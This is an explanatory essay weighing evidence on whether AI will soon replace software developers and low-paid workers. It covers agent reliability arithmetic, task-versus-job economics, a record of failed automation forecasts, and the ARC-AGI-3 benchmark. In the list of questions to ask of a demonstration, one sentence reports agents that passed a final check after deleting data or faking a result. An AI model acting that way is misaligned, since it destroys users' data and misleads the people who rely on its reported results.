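# Will AI soon replace developers and low-paid workers? The evidence, and the gap between current AI and general intelligence

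## What it would mean for AI to replace a worker

Two common predictions are that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon replace software developers, who design, write and maintain computer programs, and that it will soon replace low-paid workers such as call-centre agents, fast-food order takers, drivers and warehouse hands. Replacement here means that fewer people work in an occupation because AI does what they did. A change in how people spend the working day does not count.

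Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told CNN that software engineers' jobs would begin to disappear before the end of 2026, according to Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026). The chief executive of SAP, one of the largest makers of business software, said AI could replace all of SAP's human developers within a few years, according to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026). Other company leaders and some researchers expect the same for low-paid work.

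On the other side, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI causes mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. AI companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes in *Built for broad benefit* that the human role grows more important as AI becomes more capable. Several of these speakers have a commercial interest in the question. Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing when Cherny gave his interview, and OpenAI has reasons to reassure people. Cherny's forecast was also milder than the headline. He expected some people to keep the title of engineer while spending more time working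 with designers and deciding what to build, and he said he could not predict how long the change would take.

Most of the recent forecasts rest on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code or using a website, over many steps without a person directing each one. At every step the model produces some reasoning and an action, receives the result, such as an error message, and continues from there. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs. Coding runs averaged 28 steps, runs at a computer terminal averaged 33, and the longest run reached 200.

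### Four questions

Between an impressive system and a lost job lie four questions that people often run together:

1. Can the system do a given task once?
2. Can it do the task reliably, time after time, under ordinary conditions?
3. Can it do the whole job?
4. Does employment fall as a result?

These claims need different evidence. One honest demonstration can show that a system can do a task, but it takes repeated trials to show that the system does it reliably. Judging whether it can do the whole job requires knowing what workers do besides the demonstrated task. A claim about employment requires comparing job figures with an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

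The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably is larger than most test scores suggest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each model every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the paper's consistency score is (2p − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and a model that succeeds four times in five gets 0.36. Consistency was low for every model. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy improved a lot, and many models still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Two benchmarks are a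 narrow sample, and stronger models have come out since. But whatever the model, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person checks its work, and still be unacceptable on its own.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a task takes N steps, every step has to be right, and each step goes right with probability p whatever happened before it. The task succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. The chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

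Now suppose that the agent, or some checker attached to it, catches and repairs nine errors in ten. The error rate that counts falls from 1% per step to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 0.999^100, about 90%. More generally, if a share c of errors gets repaired, the effective success rate per step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − c). Each extra nine of reliability allows a task ten times as long at roughly the same odds:

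| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

All this assumes that errors are independent and that every step is needed. Real agents violate both assumptions. In the coding runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled step by step, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The coding figures imply that about 4.8% of steps go wrong over a long run. If those errors were independent, about a quarter of 28-step runs would have none, but because errors cluster, the share is closer to two in five. So p^N understates the share of runs without errors and overstates the chance that a run will succeed once it has made an error.

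Agents can also recover from a mistake. After a first mistake, coding agents still solved the task 72% of the time, but computer-use agents did so only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback. In coding, a failing test exposes the error and a passing one confirms the repair. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake in only about one run in seven. A repair rate of nine in ten therefore looks optimistic for an agent working alone, especially where nothing tests its work.

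Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the study covered only failures and relied on a language model for labelling, its figures cannot show how often agents recover from errors. They do suggest that the information needed for a repair is often available.

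Outside checking can work extremely well if the task suits it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes just over a million moves with twenty disks. Each move went to a separate model call, and answers were sampled until one led every other by k votes. When a right answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, it wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). At p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, that leaves about one error in 96 million moves, enough to finish the puzzle without a mistake about 99% of the time. The method needs steps defined in advance, each small enough that the right answer is likelier than any wrong one, and few jobs come divided that way.

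*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, found that p^N fit the results best of three curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed near perfect up to some length and then fell off sharply. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed the same law with time in place of steps. Under this law, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work would have a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

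He gave the idea up in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis showed agents doing better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant failure rate predicts. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the risk of failure may not fall during a task after all, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Time horizons, which measure the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a system completes half the time, are therefore a poor guide to performance at the 99% level that much paid work requires.

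### Tasks, jobs and employment

A task is one piece of work, while a job is the bundle of tasks, decisions and responsibilities for which an employer pays one person. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that AI can do an entire job. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, and a job has τ core tasks drawn independently from them, that probability is β^τ. If AI can do 90% of all tasks, the probability is about 35% for a job with ten core tasks.

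The formula probably understates full automation, because the tasks in one job tend to be similar, and a system that can do one of them can often do others like it. It also leaves out a more ordinary way to lose jobs, since an employer may need far fewer people if AI does nine tasks in ten. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, responds to a comment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It examines when the remaining work becomes a better and more productive job, and when it becomes a smaller one that fewer people do. Crossing tasks off a list cannot answer this, because the tasks that remain may grow and new ones may appear.

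Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to spend much of their time on arithmetic, tables and spotting discrepancies. After computers took over those tasks, accounting clerks' wages rose and inventory clerks' wages fell, according to work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that Harford (2025) describes in *Whose job is safe from AI?* Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the effect of automation depends on how costly it is to split the automated tasks from the rest of the job, because employers pay for jobs and not for separate tasks.

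Narayanan and Kapoor say the hard-to-split parts of a developer's work are deciding what to build, at the start, and checking and answering for what gets delivered, at the end. Writing code comes in between. Earlier studies they cite put coding at anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time. This wide range mostly reflects differences in whom the studies asked and what they counted as coding.

Whether employment then falls also depends on demand. If AI makes software or taxi rides cheaper, customers may buy more of them, and the extra business can absorb some or all of the labour saved. According to Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*, the economist James Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. This is limited reassurance, because an occupation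 that lost nine-tenths of its workers would still count as surviving, even though it would clearly meet the definition of replacement used here.

### General intelligence is a separate matter

Arguments about jobs often turn into arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI). General intelligence is, loosely, the ability to learn and do a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, but people use the term in at least three ways.

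OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the meaning of AGI closest to replacing workers, although a system could outperform people and still cost more than they do. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns new skills. An agent trained on examples of nearly every office task might come close to meeting OpenAI's definition but do badly by Chollet's standard.

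The remaining meaning is that AI matches the range of human mental abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have overtaken these two, so the scores are a poor guide to AI in late 2026. A single total can also mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to retain what it learns, like a colleague with amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, points out that this one does not settle whether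 a system that performs only when someone prompts it should qualify.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

General intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for replacing a worker. The automatic elevator has none, and it ended the occupation of elevator operator. The machine dates from 1900, but Americans took about five more decades to feel comfortable riding in one, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. An AI could score 100% on the Hendrycks scale and be unable to lift a box, because the scale leaves out motor skills, so warehouse jobs would remain. A very capable system can also leave a job in place because it costs more than the worker's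 wage, or because customers want or the law requires a person to answer for mistakes.

### What to ask of a demonstration

A demonstration shows a system doing something, and the system's maker has usually chosen and prepared the example. Six questions help in judging a demonstration.

- Who chose the task? A maker has every reason to pick one that works. Tasks that outsiders choose, or draw at random from real work, are better evidence.
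- How many attempts did it take? A system that succeeds three times in ten will produce at least one success in ten tries 97% of the time, and one success is all a video needs.
- What help did people give? Someone may have split the task into steps, corrected an error halfway through or driven the robot by remote control (teleoperation). The figure to look for is the human intervention rate, the share of cases in which a person has to step in.
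- What were the conditions? A quiet room, a tidy database or a carefully worded request can hide weaknesses that ordinary use would expose.
- What was the success rate, over how many trials, and what counted as success? Twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that passed the final check after deleting data or faking a result on the way.
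- What did it cost? An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per success, before anyone pays the person who has to work out which half to throw away.

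## Past predictions that machines would replace workers

People repeat the striking part of a forecast and leave out the details, as they do with demonstrations. The important details here are the exact wording, the deadline, and whether the forecaster meant a task, a whole job or the number of people in work.

### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon helped found AI research in the 1950s and later won the Nobel prize in economics. In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that the range of problems they handled would grow to match the range of the human mind. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), the two men expected a great deal within about ten years, including a computer world chess champion by 1967. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than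 they had predicted.

In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The quotation comes from AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of AI forecasts. No such machines existed in 1985, and none exist in late 2026, when robots still cannot do many ordinary manual tasks.

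Simon was not predicting mass unemployment, though. In 1966 he called automation a "bogeyman" in the *New York Review of Books* and argued that the world's economic problem was still scarcity. His mistaken forecast of machines' abilities is evidence of how badly experts can misjudge them, but it has little bearing on jobs.

In a study of old AI forecasts, the US foundation Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that some of the early optimism arose because some researchers believed they would work out how people think within a matter of years and could then build a machine that did the same.

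### Programming without programmers

People have predicted that programmers would become unnecessary since the first programming languages. In its 1954 proposal for FORTRAN, which let people write formulas in place of machine instructions, IBM wrote that the language should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". A few years later, the committee that designed COBOL used English-like statements so that managers could follow programs too. Both languages eliminated much tedious work, but the number of programmers grew.

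James Martin, a consultant and author, published *Application Development Without Programmers* in 1982. He put his hopes in "nonprocedural" languages, in which a person states the desired result and the computer works out the steps. Willison's *Application development without programmers* quotes the book's preface, where Martin describes "a new wave" that would change the jobs of everyone from the data-processing manager to the junior programmer. Martin expected many programmers to resist. In May 1982, the magazine *Computer* published a forecast, reproduced on the blog Modeling Languages, that automatic manufacture of software would soon cut "the size of software teams immensely".

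Neither forecast had a date more exact than "soon". Martin was partly right about the technology. Spreadsheets and database query languages let millions of office workers do things that once required a programmer. But people also wanted far more software as it became cheaper, and the United States now has several times as many programmers and developers as it did in 1982.

### The 47% figure

*The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, and this was the figure newspapers took from it. Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions for 70 of them and marked each occupation as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical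 classifier on those 70, using nine O*NET ratings of things they thought would be hard for computers, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations above 70% counted as high risk, and the 47% is the share of US workers in them.

A score of 98% is roughly the classifier's estimate of the chance that the researchers in the room would have marked the occupation as automatable, not the chance that the job will vanish. Frey and Osborne thought the automation might become possible over "perhaps a decade or two", so between 2023 and 2033, and said that they were not estimating how many jobs would be lost.

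In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid Frey and Osborne's calculation and found that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. They kept Frey and Osborne's scores but estimated risk for individual workers instead of whole occupations, because people with the same job title do different tasks. Using an international survey of workers, they estimated which tasks went with a high score, then used those tasks to predict each worker's risk. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only about a quarter of such clerks reported doing their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

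The estimate fell from 47% to 9% mostly because the later study didn't count a whole occupation as automatable just because its typical tasks were. Neither team had outcomes to test its method against, and both relied on a 2013 view of what is difficult for computers. Parts of that view are now outdated. Frey and Osborne gave developers of application software an automation risk of about 4% and physicians less than 1%. The figure for developers is surprising given the 2026 debate about whether AI will replace them.

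### Hinton and the radiologists

Three years later, in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who went on to win a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years. In a fuller version of the quotation in Inside Story, he allows that it might take ten. His prediction was therefore for 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

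He had grounds for his claim about images. In 2017 a Stanford team released CheXNet, a network trained on about 112,000 chest X-rays, which beat the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on 420 test images. But that test covered one condition on one kind of image, and a radiologist has to notice anything else the image shows. Programs have since become good enough to reduce radiologists' work. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI sorted the images and marked suspicious areas. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists, who nevertheless found more cancers. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Smithsonian Magazine that even a program more reliable than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that people would not. The remaining work can therefore be awkward, because the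 radiologist has to find a few wrong answers among many right ones.

Reading images is also only part of the job. When Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) recorded how radiologists at Vancouver hospitals spent their time, interpretation took about 36% of it. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures.

By a rough calculation, if AI halves reading time and nothing else changes, a radiologist saves 18% of the working day. If the caseload then grows by 25%, the remaining work is 0.82 × 1.25, or about 1.03 times the original amount, so the hospital needs slightly more radiologists than before. American caseloads did grow by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. The ageing population and wider insurance coverage contributed to this growth, as did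 AI tools that made scans quicker and cheaper to produce.

The same article reports that the number of active US radiologists rose by about 10% over the decade and that their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota grew by 55% from 2016, to 400. Government statisticians expect radiologist employment to grow by a further 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Payment rules also protect the profession, because the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

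At one Chinese company, the number of radiologists fell sharply as it adopted AI. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, a chain of more than 150 clinics that sells annual health checks, mostly to employers. iKang began trying out AI for the first reading of scans in 2021 and extended it to every clinic in 2025. Radiologists still read each full scan and made the final judgement, but the company estimates that this took them about half as long. It moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres and went from about 400 radiologists to 160, while still handling around 8 million images a year. Halving the reading time would by itself have left 200. The rest of the cut presumably came from pooling the work, keeping the more experienced radiologists and paying them for extra readings.

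These are the company's own figures, with no comparison group. Still, this is replacement in the strict sense at one employer. The calculation above explains it fairly well, because reading was nearly the whole job and volume did not grow.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room when Hinton spoke in 2016, thinks the prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task was within Hinton's expertise, but that the advice about training depended on much outside it. Hinton has more or less accepted this. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking purely about image analysis, and that he now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. His 2016 advice was bad, because a student who took it would have given up a profession that is short of people ten years later.

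### Amodei on code and office jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026. Programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether it was secure. He said AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but gave no date.

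Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant Anthropic's own, which is the charitable reading, the AI share was in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. About seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the share nearer to 50% of merged lines, meaning lines that engineers accept into the shared codebase. Also counting scripts that someone runs once and throws away might have brought it close to 90%. Redwood judged the forecast false, and was more bothered that Amodei had called it "absolutely true" before qualifying this to "on many teams".

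By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, up from almost nothing about fifteen months earlier. Amodei's prediction was still too early even for his own company, probably by most of a year. Individual employees' statements also deserve some caution, since Boris Cherny had already put the company-wide figure at "pretty much 100%" in January (Fortune, 2026).

In another article that month, Fortune (2026) put the share lower, at 20% to 40%, in most other businesses. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which adds that nobody has measured the share across the whole industry. The best broad evidence may be JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of over 15,000 professional developers between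 May and July. On average, they said agents alone had written about 47% of their code in the previous month. The averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112% because people answered in ranges, and scaling them to total 100% gives agents about 42%. The agents' share of all lines is probably higher, because the survey counts each developer equally, however much code they produce.

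This doesn't settle what will happen to developers, who spend much of their time on work other than writing code. In January 2026 Amodei made a broader forecast, that AI might be six to twelve months from handling most of software engineers' work, so that forecast runs until January 2027. A year earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had said that his company would probably have an AI that was "a sort of mid-level engineer" in 2025, but he never said how to judge whether an AI met that description.

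In May 2025, Amodei said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. His statements have varied since then. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* that in May 2026 Amodei said people whose work is 90% automated might do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, and that in June he warned that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

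Peter McCrory, who runs economics at the same company, wrote in July that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment, even among workers whose tasks people most often hand to Claude. He did see weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. He predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year, to July 2027.

US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month and 178,000 people left the workforce, so the rate makes the job market look slightly better than it was. Still, it is far below 10%. Anthropic's economists have published scenarios, without probabilities, in which white-collar unemployment in 2030 is 2.9%, 4.5% or 17.9%, according to The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five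 white-collar jobs* (2026). Only the 17.9% scenario resembles what Amodei described.

### Jobs that machines did end

Machines have ended jobs, usually slowly. Elevator operator is the only occupation in the 1950 US census that automation eliminated, and operators kept their jobs for about half a century after the automatic elevator appeared. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* mentions that telegraph operators lost their work because people stopped sending telegrams, not because a machine took over the task. A count of automated occupations does not include losses of that kind.

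Telephone operators are a more instructive example because there were so many of them. In the early 1900s, connecting calls by hand was among the most common jobs for young American women. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied how the telephone company AT&T replaced these operators with mechanical switches. Inventors had developed the switches around 1890, but AT&T began installing them only at the end of the 1910s. It converted more than half of the US network between 1920 and 1940 and finished in 1978. Because cities converted at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had converted with cities that had not yet done so.

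Automatic telephone switches eliminated most operators' jobs in the cities that adopted them. Later generations of young women were about as likely to work as before, because secretarial and service jobs grew. But ten years later, the operators themselves were more likely than similar women elsewhere to have a lower-paid occupation or no job. Most of this would not have shown up in total employment, and similar losses now would be hard to see in the unemployment rate. If a fifth of the workers in an occupation of 2 million lost their jobs and found no others, the US rate would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point, well within its normal fluctuations.

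### The sceptics' record

Doubters have often been wrong too, mostly about what machines can do. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, according to RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020). He was describing the programs of his day, but he lost to one two years later. John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, saved Amodei's code forecast in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. When the year was up, he wrote in *Claim Chowder* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that 90% of new lines, if not more, might well be coming from AI.

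Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, is a set of very hard academic questions with checkable answers. The best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the 8% was not a limit of the technology.

The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat. Claude had tools, such as web search, and the models in the original test did not. Phan and colleagues had also excluded questions that the leading models of the time could already answer, which partly explains the low initial scores. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and warned that a high score alone would not amount to general intelligence. A high score would also not show that a system can do anyone's job.

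Sceptics have an advantage in these comparisons because they seldom give a date by which their predictions could be proved wrong. McCrory's forecast is a welcome exception.

### "They were wrong before"

| Forecast | Deadline | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Missed |
| Martin, 1982: software without programmers | None | Far more programmers |
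| Frey and Osborne, 2013: 47% of US jobs at high risk | 2023–2033 | **Open**; no losses on that scale |
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists, stop training them | 2021, at most 2026 | Wrong about the job, partly right about images |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; over 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 |
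| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level office jobs gone, 10–20% unemployment | May 2030 | **Open**; unemployment 4% |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most of software engineers' work | January 2027 | **Open** |
| McCrory, July 2026: no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI | July 2027 | **Open**; holding so far |

People often dismiss new forecasts of job losses by pointing to earlier ones that proved wrong. In *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, Luis Garicano notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also expects AI to take over much of customer support, has been predicting the disappearance of jobs since at least 2015. Garicano contrasts this with a US unemployment rate of 4.1%, half a percentage point above its level when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The expected arrival of driverless cars was also pushed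 back for years.

Past predictions justify scepticism about forecast dates, especially when an expert on the technology is forecasting employment. They cannot give a reliable failure rate, because they are a handful of famous cases that people remember because they failed. But the failures had causes that could recur with any technology. Hinton predicted the loss of a job from a machine's ability to do one task, and the switch from operators to automatic exchanges took decades because AT&T had to rebuild its network.

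The record of failed predictions is much weaker as proof that replacement will not come. If replacement arrives in 2035, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, just as they all would have if it were never going to come. Someone who predicted in 1910, 1920, 1930 and 1940 that elevator operators would be gone within ten years would have been wrong all four times, even though the job eventually disappeared.

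Under a simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, if something has not happened in n years, and one starts with no idea how likely it is in any given year, the chance of it happening in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). Counting from Simon's 1965 forecast, n is 61 and the chance for the next five years is about 7%. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, n is 4 and the chance is 50%. Neither figure is a serious estimate, and the second depends almost entirely on the assumption of starting with no idea. The figures differ only because of the starting year, and that choice depends on whether the machines of 1965 and those of 2026 belong in the same series, which cannot be settled from the past failures.

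A more useful test is whether the obstacles that defeated an old forecast still exist. Simon's contemporaries thought they needed a theory of how people think, but language models learn from text without one. Martin's languages needed someone who could state a problem exactly in a formal notation, whereas an agent can take a vague request in English, try something and read the error message. Software also spreads without anyone rebuilding a telephone network, so the long delays of the past are a better guide to robots than to code. But American radiologists are still hard to replace because of payment rules, the growing number of scans and the two-thirds of their working day spent on other tasks.

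## Learning an unfamiliar game: the ARC-AGI-3 test

Giving today's systems tasks they have not practised is one way to check whether they differ from the machines of earlier forecasts. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to do this. In spring 2026, people who doubted that language models were close to general intelligence often cited the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, because the leading models scored below 1% on it. By early December one model had scored 100%.

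### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet set out the idea behind the tests in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training examples. A chess program may beat every human and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet instead judges intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills. Roughly, his measure divides the difficulty of the new situations a system can master by the knowledge it started with plus the experience it needed. If two people with the same background become equally good at a card game, one after ten minutes and the other after ten hours, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

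Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games, which the foundation calls environments. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player how the game works or what counts as winning. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with its next action.

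In an early example from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player takes a symbol across a map to a matching object, and the symbol must change several times on the way. The player has to discover this by trial and error. The first level of each game is an easy lesson, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

The games rely only on ideas people have without schooling, namely that objects persist and can collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall, and some things pursue goals. The designers ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they also checked that random play almost never beat any level after the first.

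The foundation then tried 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people played each game, once, without having seen it before. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes. The foundation published 25 of the games it kept and hid the other 110, 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for an annual competition.

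ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished another. When the foundation launched the test, it said that humans score 100%, meaning that at least two people finished each game. Many readers took the figure to mean more, including the writer Alberto, who claimed in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%.

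### The scoring formula

The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it wins. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took, the level's score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Take a level with a human baseline of 20 actions that an agent completes in 40. The ratio is 20/40 = 0.5, and its square is 0.25, so the agent gets 25%. Ten times as many actions as the baseline would earn 1%. The squaring is there to punish blind trial and error. A level that the agent does not finish scores zero. (The paper's text puts the most a level can earn at 115%, but the printed formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%. This matters only for agents that beat the baseline.)

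Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. An agent that takes twice the baseline on all five levels scores 25% for the game. If it does so on the first three and then gets stuck, it scores 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%. An agent's total score is its average over all the games, and it can't exceed 100%.

The baseline was originally the second-best human player on each level. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player among those who finished the level, or the slower of the middle two if the number was even. It had found at least one level where reaching the lowest action count depended on a lucky early choice, and one such run could set the baseline for everyone. If the second-best player in the example needed 14 actions and the median player 20, the agent's 40 actions would have earned about 12% under the old rule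 and would earn 25% under the new one. In the same update, the foundation raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores. The median still leaves out everyone who gave up, so it describes a competent player more than a typical one.

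### From below 1% to 100%

Four leading models took the test at its launch in March 2026, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% under the revised rules. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better that spring. Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% around the start of June, according to Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

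In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the foundation's year-end results went further.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | With the company's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
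| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
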